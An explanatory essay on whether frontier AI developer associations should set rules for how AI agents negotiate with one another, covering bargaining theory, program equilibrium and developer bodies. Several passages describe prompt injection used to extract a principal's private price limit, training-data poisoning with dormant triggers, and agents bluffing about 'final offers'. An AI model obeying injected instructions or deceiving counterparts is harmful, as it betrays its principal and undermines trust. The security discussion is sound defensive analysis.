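# Should associations of leading AI developers set the rules for how AI agents deal with one another?

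## Why agents from different developers may fail to agree

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying, negotiating or running software. The person or company it acts for is its principal. Many agents run on models from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As people give agents more tasks, agents from different developers have to deal with one another more often. No settled rules cover how they should bargain, what they may promise, or what they should do when the other side breaks a promise.

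One proposal is that frontier developers work through an association they fund and govern, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to write common rules for how AI agents deal with one another. Some people think developers are the right ones to do this. Others think that developers lack the standing, that they should only draft rules under a public authority, or that agents need no common rules at all. Choosing among these views requires knowing what goes wrong without common rules, and whether it goes wrong even between capable agents whose developers mean well.

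### Exchanging messages and agreeing on terms

Suppose a traveller asks a personal agent to book a hotel room, and the hotel uses an agent from another company. The traveller has a maximum price, the hotel has a minimum, and neither wants to reveal its limit. Cognizant, an IT company that builds such systems, uses this case in *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) to separate two problems. It is fairly easy to get the agents to find each other and exchange information, but much harder to get them to settle on a binding price.

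Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The most detailed public account of agents on both sides of everyday trades is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without a ready-made negotiation protocol. In one exchange, a seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65 after the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference.

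Every agent in that market was a Claude model, so how easily the bike deal was made is weak evidence about a market with several developers. Another developer might not want its agent to accept $65. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) argues that an agent negotiating a contract should not split the difference if a better deal is possible, because its job is to serve its principal.

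Message formats, the technical standards that let agents exchange messages, do not settle this because they do not fix how agents should behave. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes one such standard, Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies exchange information and coordinate tasks. The agents could use a standard like this for all their haggling over the bike, and it would not determine whether $65 was the right price. Determining that requires an interaction norm, a rule on how an agent bargains, makes commitments or cooperates with agents it does not serve.

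An interaction norm could govern three things:

- **How to divide the gains.** If the buyer would pay up to $90 and the seller would take $50, any price in between leaves both better off, and the norm has to pick one.
- **Which commitments an agent may make and must honour.** May the seller's agent call $65 its final offer if it would in fact take less? If it promises to hold the bike until Friday, must it turn down $80 on Thursday?
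- **How to respond to a breach.** If the buyer never shows up, the seller's agent could demand compensation, refuse to deal again, or warn other sellers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists traits that correspond to the second and third items, including whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so is against its own interests and whether it punishes others to uphold a norm. The Foundation does not claim that every trait listed is desirable. An agent that punishes readily might deter cheats, but it might also punish an honest agent that was following a different rule.

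### Two fair rules, no deal

Negotiations can fail even when neither side is greedy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show this. Two agents each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first agent's principal gets 4 and the second's gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each principal gets 2. If the agents choose differently, neither principal gets anything.

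Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, in which several outcomes are good for all sides but the sides have opposed preferences over them. A developer can handle it by building the agent around a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs. The table applies three common formulas.

| Outcome | First party | Second party | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
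|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Shared coin toss between B and S (expected payoffs) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Choices differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects B, while maximising the smaller payoff selects S. Maximising the product selects a coin toss that both agents can see, with B on heads and S on tails. A fair coin gives the highest product. If both agents play B with probability *p*, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*, and the product of these is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = ½.

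There is a decent argument for each formula. Maximizing the sum creates the most total value, maximizing the smaller payoff protects whoever does worse, and maximizing the product is a compromise between the two. But if the first agent's developer chooses the sum and the second's chooses the smaller payoff, the first agent plays B, the second plays S, and both principals get nothing, although either concert would have been better for both. If the developers swap formulas, the first agent plays S, which suits the second principal, and the second agent plays B, which suits the first, so the payoffs are again (0,0).

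Agents may fail to agree because their developers built them to follow different principles, each reasonable on its own, for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. When they trained agents on different welfare functions and paired them, the agents failed to agree in the same way.

The problem doesn't arise in every negotiation. If the two concerts had payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), a shared coin toss would satisfy every impartial welfare function, meaning every one that ignores which party is which. Impartiality also rules out some demands, since no impartial function ranks (1,11) above (15,10). Agents may still disagree in lopsided cases where more than one outcome has a good argument for it, and a traveller dealing with a hotel chain is probably closer to that than to the symmetrical case.

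Agreeing on a formula by name would not be enough, either. Multiplying the second party's payoffs by three doesn't change what that party prefers, but the payoffs become (4,3) for B and (2,6) for S. Maximising the sum now selects S, by 8 to 7. Between the two concerts, maximising the smaller payoff now selects B, by 3 to 2. Only maximising the product still selects the fair coin. A rule such as "maximise the sum" therefore needs a common scale for measuring payoffs, and each party has a reason to misreport its own payoffs.

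### Why the agents might not work it out themselves

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that training can give agents mismatched welfare functions even if developers never deliberately choose one. Failed deals usually earn low rewards in training, so an agent learns to reach agreement with the kind of counterpart it meets there. An agent from another company may have trained with quite different counterparts.

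Torges draws an analogy with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges also cites studies in which people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with their own, but he considers these weak evidence because distrust of strangers alone could explain the result.

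Torges doubts that two capable agents could reliably settle this by talking it over. Any method for choosing whether to go by the sum of the payoffs or the smaller payoff will favour one side, so the agents face a second bargaining problem before they can solve the first. He allows that sufficiently reasonable agents might argue their way to a principle both can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will select for that kind of reasoning.

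An experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some support to this worry. Researchers gave three language-model agents different social norms, with commitments they could not trade away, and had them discuss a shared draft in rounds. Discussion alone did not reliably resolve the conflict within the rounds allowed. The researchers varied only the instructions to a fourth agent that summarised each round, for example by having it propose compromises, and the three agreed more easily when they had a focal point. This was a single artificial set-up with norms chosen to clash, but the help came from a participant with no position of its own to defend, and a common rule would play roughly the same role.

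Evidence from simpler bargaining, however, suggests that agents built on language models will seldom deadlock, at least for now. When people, language models and agents built on Bayesian statistics played the same trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the language models accepted most offers, while the Bayesian agents often rejected them and the people made concessions out of fairness.

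That may not last. As Torges points out, an agent that accepts any tolerable offer is easy to exploit, so its developer has a commercial reason to make it tougher. In an Anthropic trial where employees' agents swapped books, those told to be as tough as possible did slightly better, while more cooperative agents sometimes took a worse swap so that everyone got a book. This account comes from The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian article that mainly relays Financial Times reporting.

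### Promises that depend on the other side's code

Commitments also raise a compatibility problem. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

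One way out is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other side is bound in a specified way. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how software could make one. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The paper's program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, a stable outcome between programs that can read each other's code before acting.

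The weakness is that the programs compare only their text. If two developers separately implemented exactly the same idea, one in the programming language C++ and the other in Python, their programs would defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Even renaming a variable would have the same result. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the arrangement "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". To make it work, someone has to choose a common text, or the developers have to adopt a test that tolerates differences in the text.

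Oesterheld proposes a tolerant program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it works out what the other program would do against it and copies that. Two such programs can simulate each other without looping forever, because each step has a probability ε of stopping at "cooperate". Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate when they can prove mathematically that the opponent will. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) found that four tolerant programs built on quite different principles all cooperate with one another, but none achieves mutual cooperation with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

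That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to manage without a common text, but the two developers, who can work apart on nearly everything else, still have to choose compatible numbers. One of the four programs, PrudentBot, refuses to cooperate with programs that cooperate even with constant defectors. It first requires proof that its opponent would defect, with at least a set probability, against a program that always defects. If Oesterheld's program uses ε = 0.05, it defects against such a program 95% of the time. A PrudentBot with a 90% threshold will therefore cooperate with Oesterheld's program, but one with a 99% threshold will not.

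Language models might make the test even more tolerant, since they can judge what a program does without matching its text. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters in this way. To measure how well models read strategies, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers had scrambled every name in the code. An error rate of about one in six is high if a binding promise depends on the answer. These were also short programs, whereas a real agent's behaviour comes largely from neural-network weights that nobody can read like code.

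Even a perfect test would not settle how the agents divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. In the concert game, both B and S meet this condition. If one developer writes a program that credibly commits to B and another writes one that credibly commits to S, both get nothing.

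### Where developers could write a rule

The most accessible place is a developer's guidance to its model on how to behave, along with the manuals for the people who rate the model's answers during training. Anthropic appears to be working on such guidance. The Insider's article describes talks with law firms about how hard agents should push, when they should check with the user, and how far they should trust other agents; Anthropic declined to comment. Companies can easily share written guidance, but a line such as "bargain fairly" does not settle the choice between B and S. Instructions may also have less effect than their writers expect. In Project Deal, users who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no statistically significant advantage in price.

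Agents may also fail to agree because their developers reward them differently in training. Torges thinks developers probably cannot agree directly on their agents' decision rules, because those rules exist only implicitly in what a network has learned. They could agree on what shapes the rules, for instance by rewarding agents according to the same welfare function or training them in the same bargaining environments.

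A separate bargaining module takes the decision away from the language model. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ordinary code receives the buyer's private ceiling and the seller's private floor, then sets the price by the product formula. In practice, the price is the midpoint between the floor and either the ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. With a ceiling of $1,000, a floor of $910 and a catalogue price of $1,050, the price is $955. If the catalogue price were $950, the price would be $930. In that case, the one line of code that accounts for catalogue prices moves $25 from the seller to the buyer, so whoever writes the module also decides how the two sides split the gains.

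Developers could also put the rule into a protocol, the sequence of steps that agents must follow to trade with each other. A protocol could require sealed bids, a standard wording for commitments, or a waiting period before any penalty for a breach. It would bind every agent that trades through it, including agents whose developers did not help write it.

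## The developer bodies that exist or are planned, and what they have said about agents

Frontier developers can already discuss rules like these in the Frontier Model Forum, a developer consortium, meaning a body that AI developers fund and govern themselves. Three of its members are reportedly planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A much larger organisation, the Agentic AI Foundation, works on message formats. So far the Forum has treated agents mainly as a security problem, and the reported plans for the Authority don't mention bargaining between agents either.

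### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. It still had those six members in June 2026, according to *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee. In August 2026 the Forum's home page showed only the four founders' names, but the page may have been out of date, since it was also promoting a technical report from April 2025.

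The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, though it has a policy against lobbying. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees the director. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one employee from each of the six companies as board members, mostly from policy teams, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is little for a body that might one day have to test how agents bargain.

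The Frontier Model Forum planned to give outsiders a voice. In its founding text, *Our purpose*, it promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. In September 2024 the Forum still wrote that a global advisory board "will" inform its work. The September 2026 version of the same page doesn't mention one. The board may exist without appearing there, but the Forum's description of its own governance includes no way for non-members to influence a rule on agents.

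To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership*. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

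The Forum's capability test for membership defines a frontier model broadly, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would count if it beat everything already in wide use by December 2025, even if it trailed the newest releases. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to bring in more companies that could contribute. Still, a consumer group could not join on these terms, and a hotel chain that only receives bookings from agents probably could not either. None of the membership criteria concerns how a company's agents treat other parties' agents.

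The Frontier Model Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help people share information about both. It concentrates on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its annual report lists workstreams on biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. By March 2026 the Forum had added a workstream on nuclear risks. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, which in November 2025 awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on topics including how to evaluate agents.

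The Frontier Model Forum's work on risk frameworks gives some idea of how it might approach a rule for agents. According to the dates in its *Publications*, the Forum issued a brief on what a framework should contain in November 2024, another on risk thresholds in February 2025, and four technical reports on putting frameworks into practice between April and August. It took about nine months to go from a first outline to detailed guidance, on a subject in which its members had a strong shared interest. But the Forum describes the April report as an overview of emerging industry practices, which falls some way short of a rule that members must follow.

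The members have made a more formal arrangement on information sharing. In March 2025 they signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as follows:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a way of getting round its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might try and how.
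- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Meserole says the agreement is voluntary and all six members are party to it. It could cover some failures between agents. For example, if a hotel's agent could trick a traveller's agent into revealing the most the traveller would pay by hiding an instruction in a message, that would plausibly count as a vulnerability. Normative disagreement doesn't fit any of the three categories, because both agents are working as their developers intended.

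Antitrust law also poses a difficulty. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information it allows companies to share. Companies unsure whether they may tell one another about security flaws have even more reason to be nervous about agreeing on how their agents negotiate prices.

### What the Forum has published on agents

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) made its first substantial public statement on agents in a three-page letter to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dated 9 March 2026. The center, part of the Commerce Department, was seeking advice on agent security. The letter lists four concerns. An agent may take harmful actions, often because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It may leak private data. Someone may have corrupted its training data to plant behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger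 appears. Finally, the company deploying the agent may have given it too much access, with too few identity checks.

The Forum then recommends five areas for research and guidance. One is multi-agent interaction, and the entire entry reads: "Multi-agent interaction raises new risks, as well as opportunities for defenders." The entry on access to tools mentions the lack of guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely. The Forum was answering a question about security, so it would be unfair to read much into what it left out. But the letter shows that by early 2026 the Forum regarded interaction between agents as a subject for further work.

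A longer paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), followed in June. It sets out what developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, third parties and users can each do to keep agents secure. Its discussion of systems with many agents is mostly about teams working on a single task, where one agent hands parts of the work to others. Those agents share a goal, whereas the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent have competing interests even when they communicate securely.

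Some of the security advice would nevertheless affect how agents bargain. The Forum warns about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's message, look up private data and send it out. Meta has proposed preventing any agent from having all three at once.

A bargaining agent needs all three almost by definition. The traveller's agent has the traveller's maximum price, reads messages from an agent it has no reason to trust, and sends replies. It can't negotiate without reading and replying, and it needs the maximum price to know when to stop. A separate bargaining module like Cognizant's partly solves the problem, because it can hold the private limits. The Forum suggests the restriction for higher-risk uses and tells deployers to weigh it against usefulness, so it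 isn't trying to stop agents from negotiating. But if it ever wrote a rule on bargaining, the rule would have to fit its own security advice.

The Forum's advice on human oversight raises a similar issue for commitments. It recommends that agents ask for confirmation before they take high-stakes or irreversible actions. This protects the traveller from an agent that books the wrong week, but it also makes the agent's acceptance provisional until the traveller approves it, and the hotel has to decide whether to hold the room in the meantime. The Forum doesn't say what the hotel may assume while it waits, which a rule on commitments would need to settle. It does suggest that merchants may be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority, which would at least let the hotel know whether the agent can commit the traveller at all.

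Two of the Forum's open research questions would matter for enforcing promises. It notes that the usual login and access systems fit agents poorly because they are designed for predictable software and a single authenticated principal. It also raises the possibility of agents keeping auditable records of their inputs, reasons and approvals. With a reliable identity and a record of the exchange, a seller could show that a particular buyer's agent promised to collect the bike on Friday. The identity and the record would not establish how the seller's agent may respond if the buyer doesn't turn up.

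The Forum does not appear to have issued any norms for how agents deal with one another. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and comments to government bodies. None of their titles refers to bargaining, commitments or cooperation between agents, and neither the March letter nor the June brief contains a rule on any of these. Another brief with agents in its title, from July 2026, is about using agents with biological tools.

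The Forum's mission probably explains this better than any decision to avoid the subject. The Forum exists to manage significant risks to public safety and security, and two agents failing to agree on a hotel room doesn't create such a risk. Agents that bargain over electricity supplies or retaliate automatically against a suspected breach might create one. The members could take up those cases under the current mandate, but a general rule on splitting the gains from trade would stretch it considerably.

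### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The name and timetable come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

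The companies are modelling the Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the Authority would copy only the industry's part of that arrangement unless a public body oversaw it too.

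A Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest description of what the Authority would do:

- support outside testing of models before their release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out safety commitments they have already made voluntarily;
- certify independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

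None of this concerns bargaining between agents. Incident reports might cover some of that bargaining, but only if the members agreed that an agent's broken promise was a safety or security incident. Certified auditors would be more useful, because they could check a developer's claim that its agents follow a common rule. The Forum has published guidance on outside assessments, but certifying the assessors would go further.

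The working group has also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some. 李 reports that the membership rules are undecided too, and describes the Authority as meant to have more power than the Forum to carry out its standards. However, Stan points out that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Until the companies do, it is hard to say whether a member that ignored a standard would face a fine, expulsion or nothing.

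The names under discussion suggest the companies want leaders from outside their staff. They have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, to be chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have also approached Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Other names in the Chinese account include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list.

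Even with an outside chief executive, the Authority would still be a developer consortium if the three companies paid for it and chose its board. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because testing requires expensive computing and highly paid staff. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to respond to public concern.

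### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October 2026 that it had 305 members, less than a year after its launch. About 60 of them had joined in the previous quarter. They include the Chinese technology company Ant Group, the Gates Foundation, Royal Bank of Canada, SoftBank and Dell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Mozilla and several universities joined as associate members. The Forum, by contrast, has six members, all American technology companies.

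The Foundation's best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 to connect agents to outside data, tools and software. Ant Group says it will contribute its experience with communication between agents and with tasks that a user authorises across several systems. The Foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, says new members are asking how agents prove who they are, how others can verify their actions, and who is accountable when an agent acts for someone.

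Answers to those questions would make an agreement between agents easier to trust. But like message formats, they would not settle which price is fair, or whether the hotel must honour an agreed price if someone else offers more an hour later.

A technical standard also leaves a lot to the people who use it. The Model Context Protocol lets users grant an agent access to a tool for a single task, which helps protect private data. But in its June brief, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that the security of such controls depends on how carefully each company implements them. If so, an instruction to bargain fairly probably depends even more on the company, because a program can't check it mechanically the way it can check a permission.

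The Foundation and the Forum would therefore have different advantages in setting a norm for how agents deal with one another. The Foundation includes far more of the businesses that would be subject to the norm, while the Forum's members train the models and so have more direct influence over whether agents follow it.

### What developers already tell their own agents

A common rule would also have to fit with each developer's existing rules. Some of these limit how an agent may deal with any outsider, including another agent. The Frontier Model Forum describes several in its June brief. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to the hotel booking.

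| Developer | Existing rule or proposal | Possible effect on the booking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents do not automatically open web links that are not already publicly indexed | The traveller's agent may not open a one-off payment link from the hotel |
| Anthropic | Agents connect to outside services through a directory of vetted tools, though users can add their own | The agent may not reach the hotel's booking tool until the traveller adds it |
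| Meta | An agent should not combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication | The agent may need a person or a separate program to handle the traveller's maximum price |

Each of these precautions is sensible, but together they mean that if a hotel sent the same offer to three travellers' agents, one could stop at the link, another at the tool and the third at the price. A common rule on how to close a deal would have to specify steps that all three agents could complete, so the developers would need to compare their security measures before defining fairness.

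Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow other agents' instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they act with ill intent.

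OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks the sources from which a model may receive instructions. By default, text that reaches the model through a tool or a quoted document has no authority. If the hotel's agent sends "accept this price" that way, an OpenAI model should treat it as information about what the hotel wants. The two companies largely agree on this point, since neither wants its agent to take orders from the other side. The Forum's brief also mentions developers that train models to rank instructions this way.

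Honesty could be harder to agree on. Many people would regard it as ordinary haggling when the seller's agent in the earlier example calls $65 its final offer although it would take less. But the statement is false, and Anthropic asks Claude to basically never lie to anyone it interacts with. If another developer lets its agents bluff, buyers' agents will learn to ignore the phrase "final offer," and a Claude agent that uses it truthfully may lose sales that both sides wanted. A shared rule could fix this by banning the bluff or treating the phrase as meaningless. A ban would be a bigger change for the developer whose agents bluff, while treating the phrase as meaningless would take away an honest agent's simplest way of showing that it has reached its limit.

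Neither company's text includes a formula for dividing the gains. An agent could be honest and courteous, ignore the other side's orders, and still hold out for the deal it prefers while its counterpart holds out for another, even if both would prefer either deal to none. Anthropic has reportedly talked with law firms about how hard its agents should push, which suggests that it is still working this out. A common rule may therefore be relatively easy to negotiate now, because a company will have more to lose by changing its approach once it has trained its agents and advised its customers on it.

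## The case for letting frontier developers set the rules

Torges made the most developed argument for this position in an article he announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021. He worries about what would happen if two AI systems powerful enough to fight wars or divide up the resources of space failed to reach a deal. He claims that the companies building such systems are better placed to make them compatible now than the systems will be later. His reasoning also applies to agents that buy folding bikes and book hotels, although the lower stakes weaken parts of it.

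### Why more capable agents might still fail

Torges starts from the point that developers who train agents separately may give them incompatible ideas of a fair division, and incompatible beliefs as well. Suppose a seller's agent truthfully calls $65 its final offer. A buyer's agent that trained mostly against bluffers may hold out for $60, although its principal would happily have paid $65. The deal then fails even if both agents have the same view of fairness. Torges calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is the belief an agent starts from before it sees any evidence. Many priors are reasonable, and which one an agent has could depend on something as incidental as the random numbers its network starts training with.

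Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help AI agents reach a settlement. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, neither government wanted a nuclear war, yet they came close to one. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to settle, because bargaining skill doesn't determine which of several acceptable settlements both sides will pick. Each might also have committed to refusing unfair terms to be harder to exploit. An AI agent could learn that habit in training or copy it from people.

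More recent theory allows for the same failure. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni describes agents that can make credible commitments before they start to bargain. One agent might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and to accepting no less than half otherwise. If the other has already committed to taking 70%, their demands are incompatible, and each does whatever it would do without a deal. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that capable agents will settle on an equilibrium or on any standard formula for dividing the gains. This modeling choice makes the failure logically possible but doesn't show how often it would happen.

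Choosing a shared principle is itself a bargaining problem, so Torges sees "incompatibility problems all the way down". Training may also have given the agents preferences they can't easily give up by the time they meet. If he is right, someone has to make the agents compatible before they make commitments, and developers control the agents at that stage.

### Not knowing who will benefit

Developers would also have to choose between rules that favour different sides. Torges thinks this would be easier for developers than for their agents, because developers don't yet know which rule will favour them.

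The concert game shows how this could work. Suppose every deal between agents has that game's payoffs, with the seller as the first party. Rule B gives the seller 4 and the buyer 1, while rule S gives each 2. Suppose also that each developer wants the highest average payoff for its customers. A developer whose agents act for sellers in half their deals and for buyers in the other half expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 from rule B and 2 from rule S. Every such developer prefers B, even though B gives the buyer less than S does in every deal.

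Now suppose one developer's agents act for sellers 80% of the time and another's only 20%. The first developer expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 from B, and the second expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Both still expect 2 from S, so the first prefers B and the second prefers S, which is the same conflict their agents would have had.

| Share of deals in which the developer's agents act for the seller | Expected payoff from B | Expected payoff from S | Preferred rule |
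|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 2 | B |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| 33⅓% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2 | S |

A rough balance is enough. If a developer's agents act for sellers in a share *q* of their deals, it expects 1 + 3*q* from B, which is more than 2 whenever *q* is above one third. Two developers whose agents dealt only with each other would therefore agree on B if each developer's agents acted for the seller in more than a third of the deals.

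Developers who don't yet know their future market shares can agree on a rule even if the market will end up lopsided. Suppose both developers know that one will end up with 80% of the market and the other with 20%, but each thinks it is equally likely to be either. Each then expects ½ × 3.4 + ½ × 1.6 = 2.5 from B, so both would agree to B today, although one will later wish it had chosen S.

Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting the better half of a deal. Loss aversion could in principle lead a developer to choose the safe payoff of 2 from S, but it would have to be strong. Compared with S, B offers an even chance of gaining 1.4 or losing 0.4, so a developer would have to weigh losses more than three and a half times as heavily as gains to reject B.

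Human negotiators may not know what the best available deals are. Torges quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know the full range of possible deals quickly turn to tactics for getting their favourite, while those who don't know it have more reason to explore together. But they may also settle for a deal that leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

The argument also works only if developers are confident that reaching some agreement is worth much more than holding out for the best one. That is plausible if the alternative is war, but a traveller whose agent can't agree with one hotel will usually try another. If the next hotel would leave the traveller with a payoff of 1.5, the agent shouldn't accept B, which offers only 1. Everyday deals therefore give developers a weaker reason to compromise than the cases Torges had in mind.

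Even developers who know their shares could sometimes strike a bargain. If they move from S to B, the first developer gains 1.4 per deal and the second loses 0.4, so both would be better off if the first gave the second compensation worth between those amounts. The compensation needn't be money. Torges points out that an institution that deals with several issues at once makes it easier to trade a concession on one for a concession on another, which is an advantage of a standing association like the Frontier Model Forum. However, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from beneficial cooperation.

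### What developers could agree on

The practical case begins with access. A hotel can refuse to deal with an agent, and a government can penalise the company that runs it, but only the developer can change how the underlying model learns to bargain. How reliably training can instil a particular rule is a separate question. Torges lists four examples of what developers might agree on:

- a welfare function for their agents to maximise together, with policies for identifying and punishing agents that depart from it;
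- a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, which would combine the agents' differing accounts of their situation into one and then apply an agreed solution to it;
- common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's bargaining behaviour during training;
- written guidelines on how an agent should behave in high-stakes bargaining.

A welfare function would not be enough by itself. In the symmetrical case of (3,2) and (2,3), two agents that both maximise the sum would still need a shared tie-break, such as a coin toss, to choose the same deal. They could also disagree about the payoffs, for example if the hotel's agent thinks rooms are scarce that week and the traveller's agent thinks there are plenty. The procedure in the second item would address that disagreement, provided the agents reported honestly.

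The last two items look easiest because developers already write documents of this kind. Common training environments would take more work, but some of the groundwork exists. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, reports that the Foundation took on OpenEnv, a project for the simulated environments in which agents learn by trial and error. Agents from different developers could in principle practise bargaining with one another in such environments before release, as Torges also suggests.

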